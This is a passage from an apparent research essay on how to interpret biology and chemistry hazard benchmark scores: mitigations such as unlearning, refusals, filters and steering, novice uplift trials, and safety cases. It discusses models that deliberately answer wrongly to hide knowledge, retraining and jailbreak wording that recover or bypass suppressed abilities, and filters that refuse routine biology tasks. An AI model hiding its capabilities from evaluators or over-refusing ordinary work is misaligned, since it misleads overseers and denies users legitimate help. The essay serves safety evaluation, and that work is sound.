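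The experiment is probably better evidence about RMU than about low scores. If RMU works on a new model as it did on Zephyr-7B, that is a reason to think the new model is less dangerous when customers can only send it questions. The developer could have believed this before testing the new model. A low score then adds a check that the procedure ran properly. This check is modest but useful, since some of the procedures that Li and colleagues tried did fail, and the scores showed it.

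### Combining knowledge with compliance

Bowen and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, give low scores a larger role. In early 2025 they proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities before mitigation and whether it refuses dangerous requests afterwards. A model that is weak before mitigation and refuses reliably afterwards is likely to be safe even if anyone can download it. A weak model that complies with dangerous requests may still be safe to release, but its developer should improve its refusals before building a stronger model. A capable model that refuses reliably may be safe to offer through the company's own service, with the weights kept secure. If a capable model complies with dangerous requests, its developer should strengthen the mitigations before any release.

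To try the scheme out, they measured knowledge with WMDP's roughly 400 chemistry questions. For compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite those questions as open-ended requests, used a safety classifier to keep only the ones it judged unsafe, and put the remaining 39 to each model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, gives the limits as 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, and calls both arbitrary. The paper also considers an accuracy limit of 80%. Applying the scheme at both limits gives:

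| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | With a 60% accuracy limit | With an 80% accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen mitigations first | May be safe to release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Company's own service only | May be safe to download |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe to download | May be safe to download |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe to download | May be safe to download |

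Depending on where the accuracy limit is set, OpenAI either must guard o1's weights or might be able to release them. A low score under this scheme is therefore only as reassuring as the argument for the limit, and justifying a limit would require evidence about what a model that scores 60% or 80% can help someone do.

The accuracy figure must also reflect what the model could do without its mitigations. Bowen and colleagues used the public versions in place of unmitigated models, which works only if refusal training has little effect on the scores. When they retrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family to stop refusing, refusals fell sharply but chemistry accuracy held up, which supports that assumption.

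The shortcut would fail for a model that has undergone unlearning. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, "meaning it does not refuse any user queries". An unlearned model could meet the no-refusal condition by answering every query, even if it answered badly. If an evaluator took its low score as the pre-mitigation score and the developer then added refusal training, the scheme would put the model in the safest category. But an attacker who downloaded the model might recover the knowledge by retraining it. The evaluator therefore has to use the score from before the unlearning.

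Finally, the compliance rate must stay low even when people try to raise it. A rate of 10–15% on 39 requests is only four to six answers. If we treat the 39 as a random sample, five answers are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 27%, which could be above the 20% limit. An attacker may also be able to remove the refusals. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on unrestricted data, which the researchers considered a trivial way to remove its safeguards. They recommend separately testing how easily attackers can get around mitigations. Without those tests, low compliance is mainly evidence of how the model responds to people who ask plainly.

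### Scores that reward wrong answers

Some software turns a low hazardous-knowledge score directly into a high safety score. *Harmful Knowledge*, an evaluation on LatticeFlow's testing platform, uses four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cyber attacks and converts a model's accuracy into a "safety score" between 0 and 1. A model that answers 25% correctly, the rate expected from guessing, gets 1.0. The score falls to about 0.5 at 63% accuracy and to 0 at 100%. On this scale, unlearning would raise Yi-34B's biology safety score from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

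The score also falls when accuracy drops below 25%, reaching 0 when a model gets everything wrong. This is a sensible precaution because a model needs to know the right answers to avoid them all. LatticeFlow treats this pattern as a signal that an attacker could exploit.

The precaution has a gap, because LatticeFlow marks a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that knows every answer but refuses three questions out of four would have an accuracy of 25% and get a perfect safety score, the same as a model that knows nothing. If it refused every question, its accuracy would be 0% and its safety score would be 0. LatticeFlow also reports raw accuracy, which distinguishes a model that gets everything wrong from one that gets everything right, but both models with perfect safety scores would show 25%.

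A high safety score is reassuring only if the wrong answers come from ignorance. An evaluator could check this by counting refusals separately, testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and asking for the same knowledge in ordinary sentences. It also matters that nobody has trained the model to score near 25%. LatticeFlow explains the tool's purpose by saying that safety training can make a model less willing to discuss dangerous topics without removing the knowledge, which is why the score shouldn't give credit for refusals.

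### Arguments that a model is unable to do harm

The most ambitious use of low scores is in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. Bowen and colleagues describe one kind, the inability argument, that the model lacks dangerous capabilities even before mitigation, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker can get past the refusals. The alternative is to argue that the mitigated model reliably refuses. They found in their early-2025 survey that Anthropic relied mainly on showing that its models lacked certain capabilities, while Google emphasised that refusals had increased.

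Bowen and colleagues want developers to find out whether their mitigations work before a more capable model depends on them, so they reject the view that a developer can stop testing once either argument succeeds. This supports collecting more evidence, but it leaves open whether a well-supported inability argument would show that the present model is safe.

Inability arguments can reverse the one-sided rule. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may still lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into the steps of making a weapon. If a model needs both the knowledge and other abilities to give dangerous help, then a model without the knowledge can't give that help, and having the knowledge is only weak evidence that a model can. A low score would then be more conclusive than a high one, as it was for unmitigated models in the invented example.

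The argument works only if the model itself needs the knowledge, and an attacker may be able to supply the missing facts from a textbook. Bowen and colleagues count tools such as a search engine as part of the model, so a low score from the model alone would not show that the whole system is incapable. The test must also cover enough of the ways to cause harm. Li and colleagues criticise developers' private tests for covering too few, since a model that does badly on a few specific routes isn't guaranteed to be safe on the others. Their WMDP benchmark is broader, but they deliberately left out further material on how somebody might release a pandemic pathogen.

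The score must also come from a version without mitigations, after testers have tried at least as hard as an attacker would to get its best performance. Under those conditions, a low score can be the main evidence in a safety case, and a rule that ignored it would discard useful information. But few leading models could now benefit. Grok 4.6 answers about nine in ten of WMDP's biology questions correctly with its safeguards off, so its developer could use that test to argue inability only by altering the model first and using the post-mitigation score.

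## The argument that high scores do not show uplift either

The dispute so far has mostly been about low scores, but other critics think the one-sided rule relies too much on high scores. They argue that even if a model answers hard questions about viruses better than a virologist, a beginner who uses it may still be unable to grow a virus.

Ho and Berg (2025) examine this view for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They looked for biological tests in the publications of eight AI companies and found them for only four. They conclude that a low score on a question-and-answer test is "a good sign" that a model adds very little danger, while a high score is "highly ambiguous", which nearly reverses the rule.

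They describe two objections that such tests don't address. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words (researchers call this somatic tacit knowledge). The second is that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

If the objection about physical skill is right, giving beginners a high-scoring model should do little to improve their lab work. In the summer of 2025, researchers tried this with more than a few people.

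### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

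The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and did not teach them laboratory technique. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those with AI could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, without safety filters. At the start, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues chose these companies' models partly because they did well on VCT, where o3 had scored about twice the expert average. The trial was therefore a fairly direct test of whether high-scoring models give uplift.

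The five tasks used harmless materials but resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assembling two loops of DNA, and getting cells to produce particles of a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring a quantity of RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

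Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%, against five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, and also with AI raising it to more than two and a half times what it would have been. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

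| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

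None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. This result calls for some caution because it excludes people who dropped out and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

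There were other signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and success on the whole core sequence by 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is best treated as exploratory.

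### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With a gap that wide, 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could substantially change the comparison.

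Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would have raised it to about 17%.

A null result in a trial is in some ways like a low score on a test, and the same arithmetic shows how reassuring it should be. If AI really tripled the odds, a trial like this would still have come out non-significant 27% of the time. If AI made no difference, it would have come out non-significant at least 95% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.28, which is useful evidence against a tripling. For a doubling the ratio is about 0.67, which is weak. (The evidence is a little stronger than this, since the AI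 group did slightly worse than the other group and didn't merely fail to do significantly better.)

Other limits make the result hard to apply to a real attack. Participants had an easier job than an attacker because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into a single project. But they also had only eight weeks, could not ask another person for help, and were presumably less determined than someone planning mass murder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

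### Gains at a keyboard

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, had a very different result. Beginners worked on biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. The problems came from eight sets, including VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones.

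The headline figure, that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is still a very large gain. On VCT, beginners averaged 27.7% with AI, above the expert average, and 5.1% without it. On a programming task about designing DNA fragments, they averaged 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it.

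The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The difference is probably real, because the Active Site interval for the core tasks, converted roughly to odds, has an upper limit of about 3 and barely overlaps the interval of Zhang and colleagues.

But much of the gain on computer-based tasks is poor evidence that users could do anything with the knowledge. A beginner who copied a model's answers to VCT would get the model's score, so a model with a high VCT score will almost automatically raise the score of a user willing to defer to it. The DNA design task is closer to real work, and the gain on it was very large.

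One of the eight sets, a long virology design task, showed no gain. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method. The internet group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mostly by finding the paper. An omission in the instructions to participants and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret. Still, it fits the suspicion that much of the uplift consists of finding published information, which a determined attacker might manage without AI.

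Beginners with AI often scored below the AI working alone. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone averaged 49.2% and the beginners using them averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam on which beginners with AI beat even the best model. But on most of the tests, much of the model's knowledge did not appear in the person's answer.

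This supports the sceptics, since a model's score overstates how much the model helps a beginner. It also suggests that uplift could grow without any change in the models, because people learn to use them better. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and deferring takes little skill.

### Trials of planning

Developers have mostly measured uplift by asking people to write plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as a control group with only the internet. The control group averaged 25%, according to Ho and Berg, so the AI group must have averaged about 63%.

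The multiplier is hard for outsiders to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme or the range of possible scores. Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as its threshold for significant additional risk, but Ho and Berg point out that five times the 25% baseline is 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, nobody could have reached the threshold, however good the model was. A gain of 2.53 times is about half the threshold, but on such a scale it would also be about half of all the possible improvement.

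Planning trials have also been small. Zhang and colleagues say earlier uplift studies had around 8 to 10 participants. Even with a good plan, someone still has to carry it out. The Anthropic result is evidence that the model gives beginners advice they can use in planning, which is more than any multiple-choice score shows, but it can't resolve the objection about physical skill.

Reflection AI's November 2026 trial of Beam has the same limitation. Participants had five hours to write a plan using only their assigned model, and the company checked each plan for 14 things it would need to work in a laboratory. One participant's outlying result distorted the comparison with Kimi K3. Reflection AI says that, given the outlier and the small sample, it can only conclude that neither model offers material uplift to beginners.

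That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. A comparison of two models among twenty people is too noisy to tell which gives more help. It also can't measure what either model adds to an internet search unless some participants have only the search. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and the trials should be much more informative.

### Why the laboratory results fell short of the scores

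The Active Site participants probably gained so little from models that outscored experts partly because the work required physical skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part was learning what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their work.

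But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. In DNA assembly, they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but got it right no more often than people without AI. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have caught these errors, but a beginner usually can't. VCT's questions come from experts and use technical terms, so the test leaves out this difficulty.

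Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They too found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. For example, a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and the right method of joining them, where a mid-2025 model had got both wrong.

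This supports both sides of the argument. It supports the sceptics because models that outscored virologists on VCT still gave beginners wrong answers about a standard procedure, so even their advice was worse than their scores suggested. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should remove it, and the trial's result would then be weak evidence about the models people use now. The result would apply much better to those models if the problem had been entirely one of physical skill.

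Newer models still fall well short on some practical judgements. In *LabBench* (a company's own benchmark, unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. This is almost exactly what the sceptics describe, but the tasks concerned drug discovery and genomics, and choosing the next experiment in original research is probably harder than following an established method, as most attackers would.

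There is also evidence that physical skill is a weaker barrier than it might seem. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an AI agent, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, that wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and successfully carried it out on a laboratory robot. An attacker with access to such a machine would need less skill of their own. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support this claim, since 55% of the people with only the internet kept human cells alive through three rounds, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But the same people mostly failed at DNA assembly and virus production, so physical skill is still a barrier for some tasks.

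### Epoch AI's view of the tests

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because its questions concern practical problems in growing animal viruses, including problems that published methods don't cover. WMDP's questions often strike them as science quiz questions. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors its writers deliberately put into published laboratory methods, and Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

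Ho and Berg think that beating experts on VCT lends some credibility to the claim that models could help an amateur. But they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test, and they found the companies' other tests hard to judge because the published descriptions gave so little detail. They would put more trust in outside evaluators, because companies have a commercial reason to test lightly or report little.

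Ho and Berg still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in adding its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they made it plausible, and nothing else had ruled it out. Ho and Berg wrote this in June 2025, before anyone had the Active Site results. Those results should have made them somewhat less worried about the models of that time, but they would not have ruled out the danger, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

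### What a warning needs to show

The main reply to the sceptics is that, under the one-sided rule, a high score only has to raise the probability of danger enough to justify the response. It does not have to prove uplift.

In the invented example from earlier, a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous gets a high score before mitigation, which raises the chance to 56%. If "dangerous" means tripling a beginner's odds in the laboratory, and a trial like Active Site's finds no significant benefit from the same model, the likelihood ratio of 0.28 lowers the chance to about 27%. The trial slightly more than cancels the increase from the high score, so it clearly matters. But a developer who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should still add safeguards, because that ratio justifies them at any chance above 10%.

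The reply works less well when nearly every model gets a high score. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that scores on most of the public biology tests were already close to the maximum. Suppose that dangerous models score high 99% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time. A high score then raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 32%. It could still act as a trigger under the rule, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it. A low score from a model tested without mitigations would be much more informative, cutting the chance to about 4%.

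VCT isn't at its ceiling yet, but leading models have been beating the expert average on it since 2025, so all of them would trigger a warning set at that average. The Active Site trial is a good reason to think that threshold was too low to mark the start of large uplift, because the models in the trial had already passed it.

Defenders of the rule also reply, rightly, that a null result on older models can't show that newer ones are safe. The sceptics who ran the trial would probably agree. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and by November 2026 the participants' main tools were more than a year old. The result still shows that a model can do very well on VCT and give a beginner little help in the laboratory, and a newer model's higher score doesn't by itself show that this has changed. The better advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found is stronger evidence of a change than another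 few points on VCT would be, though they didn't test the newer models with beginners in a laboratory.

On balance, the sceptics are right that a high score is weak evidence of uplift, and that it gets weaker as more models reach it. Developers should still respond to high scores before a trial finds uplift. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, makes a related point in a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Safeguards can take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial finds danger will be late. A high score seems good enough to justify building safeguards and testing the model more fully. Keeping a useful model from the public for a long time should require evidence closer to a measurement of uplift.

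### The data that would settle it

Estimating how much uplift a given score implies requires measuring both for the same models. The Active Site trial provides at best one such pair of measurements. Its participants could switch freely among models from three companies, so the outcome can't be matched to one model's score, and all of the leading models scored well.

A better study would give each group a different model, ranging from an old one that does badly on VCT to the best available, and give one more group only the internet. Everyone would attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks. If uplift rose with the score, developers could use the results to choose the score that triggers a warning. If uplift stayed near zero until some high score and then jumped, they could set the trigger just below the jump. If there were no relationship, the sceptics would be right, and developers should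 stop using the score even as a warning.

The same study could also test the rule that low scores never prove safety. One group would use an open model, and a second would use an unlearned copy that scored near chance. A third would use the unlearned copy after researchers had tried to retrain the knowledge into it. If the unlearned copy gave no uplift even after retraining, that would be strong evidence that its low score was a meaningful sign of safety. The study could use harmless tasks because this kind of unlearning tends to damage knowledge of ordinary virology too.

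The obstacle is the number of participants needed. For the full core sequence, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, about four times as many as Active Site had. Easier tasks need fewer people, so around 110 in each group would be enough for cell culture, where about half of the internet group succeeded. Counting the steps people complete would also help, but progress through the early steps is a less direct measure of whether anybody could finish.

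Finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Because four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was under way, METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests given to every model still predict anything. This would work for a model on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but it would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

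## What a low score means after each kind of mitigation

People who disagree about whether a low score after mitigation is evidence of safety mostly disagree about what the mitigation did to the model. A low score is good evidence of safety if the mitigation destroyed the ability, but if it only kept the ability from appearing in the test, an attacker may still be able to reach it.

### Refusals and filters

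SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biology tests into a single number. The tests range from troubleshooting laboratory experiments to writing code for laboratory machines. New models usually score higher than old ones. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky biology tasks.

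Lower scores caused by refusals don't show that these newer models know less biology. Anyone who got around the refusals would have access to the newer model's full knowledge. The overall trend is upward even when refusals count against a model, so the index probably understates how much the best models know.

A ranking can reverse depending on whether testers count refusals as wrong answers or leave them out. On SecureBio's test of molecular biology, Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions, so counting refusals as wrong puts its score below 50%, lower than GPT-5.5's 56.2%. On the questions it answered, Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5.

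Neither method works well when a model refuses most of the test. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right. Its score is 7% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if they are excluded. If it had answered everything, it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97%. The refused questions are also unlikely to be a random sample, since a model presumably refuses the ones that look most dangerous.

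Some refusals contain useful answers. When GPT-5.5 declined to help with a task about getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks, it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In one protein-design task, it said it was refusing in every run and still earned some credit. A tester who gave these runs zero because of the refusals would have missed that help.

For these reasons, SecureBio asks developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a "railfree" version of that OpenAI model, which had no filters and no trained tendency to refuse. On the DNA-order task, the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested, while the launch version refused outright. A tester with access only to the launch version would have seen no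 sign of that ability.

A refusal on one task is also weak evidence that the model will refuse the next. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that a model should either refuse or answer. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports refusal rates from under 10% to almost 100% across models. Even the best downloadable model refused less than half.

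Filters make scores even harder to interpret because they may block a subject whether or not the request is dangerous. A benchmark from Wintermute et al. (2026) has 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which acted before the model began reasoning about the task.

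A low score caused by refusals or filters is evidence of how the company's service responds to particular questions. That matters if the likely attacker is an unskilled person using the ordinary service. It is almost irrelevant to the risk from someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the filter and train away the refusals.

### Steering at run time

Some mitigations make the model answer badly instead of refusing. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that never changes the weights. The developer first runs the unwanted texts through the model and records the average internal activity they produce, grouped by topic. When a user sends a question, a separate small model compares it with those topics. If the match is close enough, the system turns the main model's internal activity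 away from the recorded pattern at one layer. Otherwise, the main model runs as usual.

On Zephyr-7B, the method cut accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while accuracy on a broad academic exam fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. It did slightly better on both measures than unlearning with RMU, which left the model at 28.20% on the cyber questions and 57.50% on the exam.

The steered model's weights hold everything they held before steering, so its lower score doesn't show that it knows less than the other model. Turani and colleagues state that the content remains and that anyone with the weights can recover the original model. They intend the method for companies that keep their weights private.

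Even on a company's server, the protection depends on the system recognising the topic. In a separate test using facts about invented authors, 86% of the questions that should have triggered the steering did so. That share fell to 74% when the researchers wrapped the questions in common jailbreak wording. The model answered the rest with its normal abilities. A model could therefore have a low average score even if the mitigation did nothing on a sizeable minority of questions.

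### Scores at chance and below it

The steered model's 26.47% is about what a model would get by guessing. On a test of *n* four-option questions, 95% of guessed scores fall within

25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*).

*ICCU* (2026) gives the number of questions in each part of WMDP, which leads to these ranges:

| Subject | Questions | Range for pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 22.6–27.4% |
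| Chemistry | 408 | 20.8–29.2% |
| Cyber | 1,987 | 23.1–26.9% |

A score of 26.47% on the cyber questions is inside the range, and RMU's 28.20% is a little above it. A score at chance means the model's answers showed no knowledge in that test, but the model may still have plenty.

A model that really lacked the hazardous knowledge should usually do better than chance. Some of the questions are harmless, for a start. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cyber questions tested knowledge its authors didn't consider dangerous. The model they studied had originally scored 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed the rest, it would score

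(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%.

If it got all of the harmless questions right, it would score about 37%.

Many questions also depend on facts that aren't in the texts researchers use for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) describes a search of those texts for longer words from each correct answer. The search found at least one such word for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cyber questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model that had forgotten everything in the cyber texts could probably still answer a fair number of the cyber questions.

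Test-taking tricks also raise scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. When an unlearned model scores close to 25%, the unlearning has probably disrupted its ability to take the test as well as its access to the facts.

*Leak@k* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models a fifth answer option, an apology for not knowing. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after a different procedure, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). The NPO model also produced gibberish in written answers, and *Leak@k* takes both results as a sign that NPO effectively removes the knowledge. But a model that had only learned to avoid the subject might also choose the apology.

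Scores far below 25% are more suspicious, which is why LatticeFlow's safety score marks them down. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers, deliberately gets those wrong, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy will be

(1 − *k*) / 4.

A score of 10% would then imply that the model knows 60% of the answers, so an evaluator would be wrong to read it as a sign of extreme ignorance.

Turani and colleagues saw the same effect in a different kind of test. They tried five ways of telling whether a text was among those the model was supposed to forget, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Before steering, all five scored close to 1. Steering pushed four of them to about 0.25. These low scores are not proof of protection, because someone who knows about the steering can reverse every verdict and score about 0.75.

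A model can score below chance without hiding knowledge. If the longest answer is right 46% of the time, each of the other three is right 18% of the time on average. A model that avoids the longest answer for some unrelated reason could score around 18%, and avoiding other clues in the options might lower its score further. Refusals and unreadable answers also lower the score when the marker counts them as wrong. An evaluator should rule out these explanations before concluding that a model is hiding knowledge, but should not treat a score far below chance as reassuring in the meantime.

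### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the weights, so its effects remain when somebody copies the model. NPO, for example, trains the model away from the answers it would have given. Like RMU, it leaves most of what the model has learned untouched.

Researchers have mostly evaluated unlearning with the same kind of test whose scores it was meant to lower. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that evaluations of removed capabilities have largely relied on multiple-choice questions and seldom required written answers. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, add that existing benchmarks don't include active attempts to extract the supposedly missing information. Their extension of WMDP includes such attempts, along with harmless questions close to the forbidden subject to check whether unlearning has damaged legitimate knowledge.

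A model that deliberately answers wrong may look just like one that doesn't know the answer. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to distinguish hidden knowledge from forgotten knowledge using an idea from criminal investigation. A suspect who sees a true detail of a crime among plausible false ones tends to react more strongly to the true one. Dingeto showed models a question with its possible answers and measured which answer their internal activity indicated was correct.

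When eight models were told to answer falsely, this method identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. Its accuracy was 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models had not learned, close to the 25% expected by chance. After unlearning, its accuracy fell to about that same level. This supports the view that unlearning does more than suppress a model's answers.

Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same, and doesn't rule out that retraining could restore it. RMU works by scrambling the model's internal activity, so a method that reads that activity would probably find little. Finding little is therefore reassuring only about attackers who can't retrain the model. Dingeto also warns that developers could train a model to defeat the method.

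Researchers have repeatedly recovered suppressed knowledge from unlearned models with modest amounts of further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports one such test on Zephyr-7B. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Brief retraining raised this to 51%, and a variation of the test raised it to 63%. The original Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% in Li and colleagues' experiments, so nearly all of the lost performance seems to have come back.

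The same work includes a hardened version of unlearning that also started at 26% but stayed there after the retraining that had raised the NPO model to 51%. An evaluator who saw only the original scores would have had no reason to prefer either model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deliberately compared models with nearly identical scores after unlearning and likewise found that some regained consistently more knowledge than others.

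The hardened model's low score is promising, but it is evidence only about the retraining its designers tried. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and found that researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps.

### Removing the training data

The strongest reason to believe that a low score reflects a lack of knowledge is that the model was never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with material on hazardous biology removed.

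Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. It let through most documents, which contained few or none of the terms, and flagged the rest. In the milder version, a small language model then judged the flagged documents from the final phase of training, to spare the harmless ones. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the final phase. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of general ability.

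*Deep Ignorance* also made the test harder to pass by guessing. It dropped the biology questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, models judged each possible answer separately, without comparing the options, and the models trained on filtered data scored at chance.

On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models, which had never seen the dangerous material, scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. The circuit-broken models had seen the material, but the treatment, which is applied after training, scrambles how they process it. This is further evidence that the model with the lowest score isn't always the one that knows the least.

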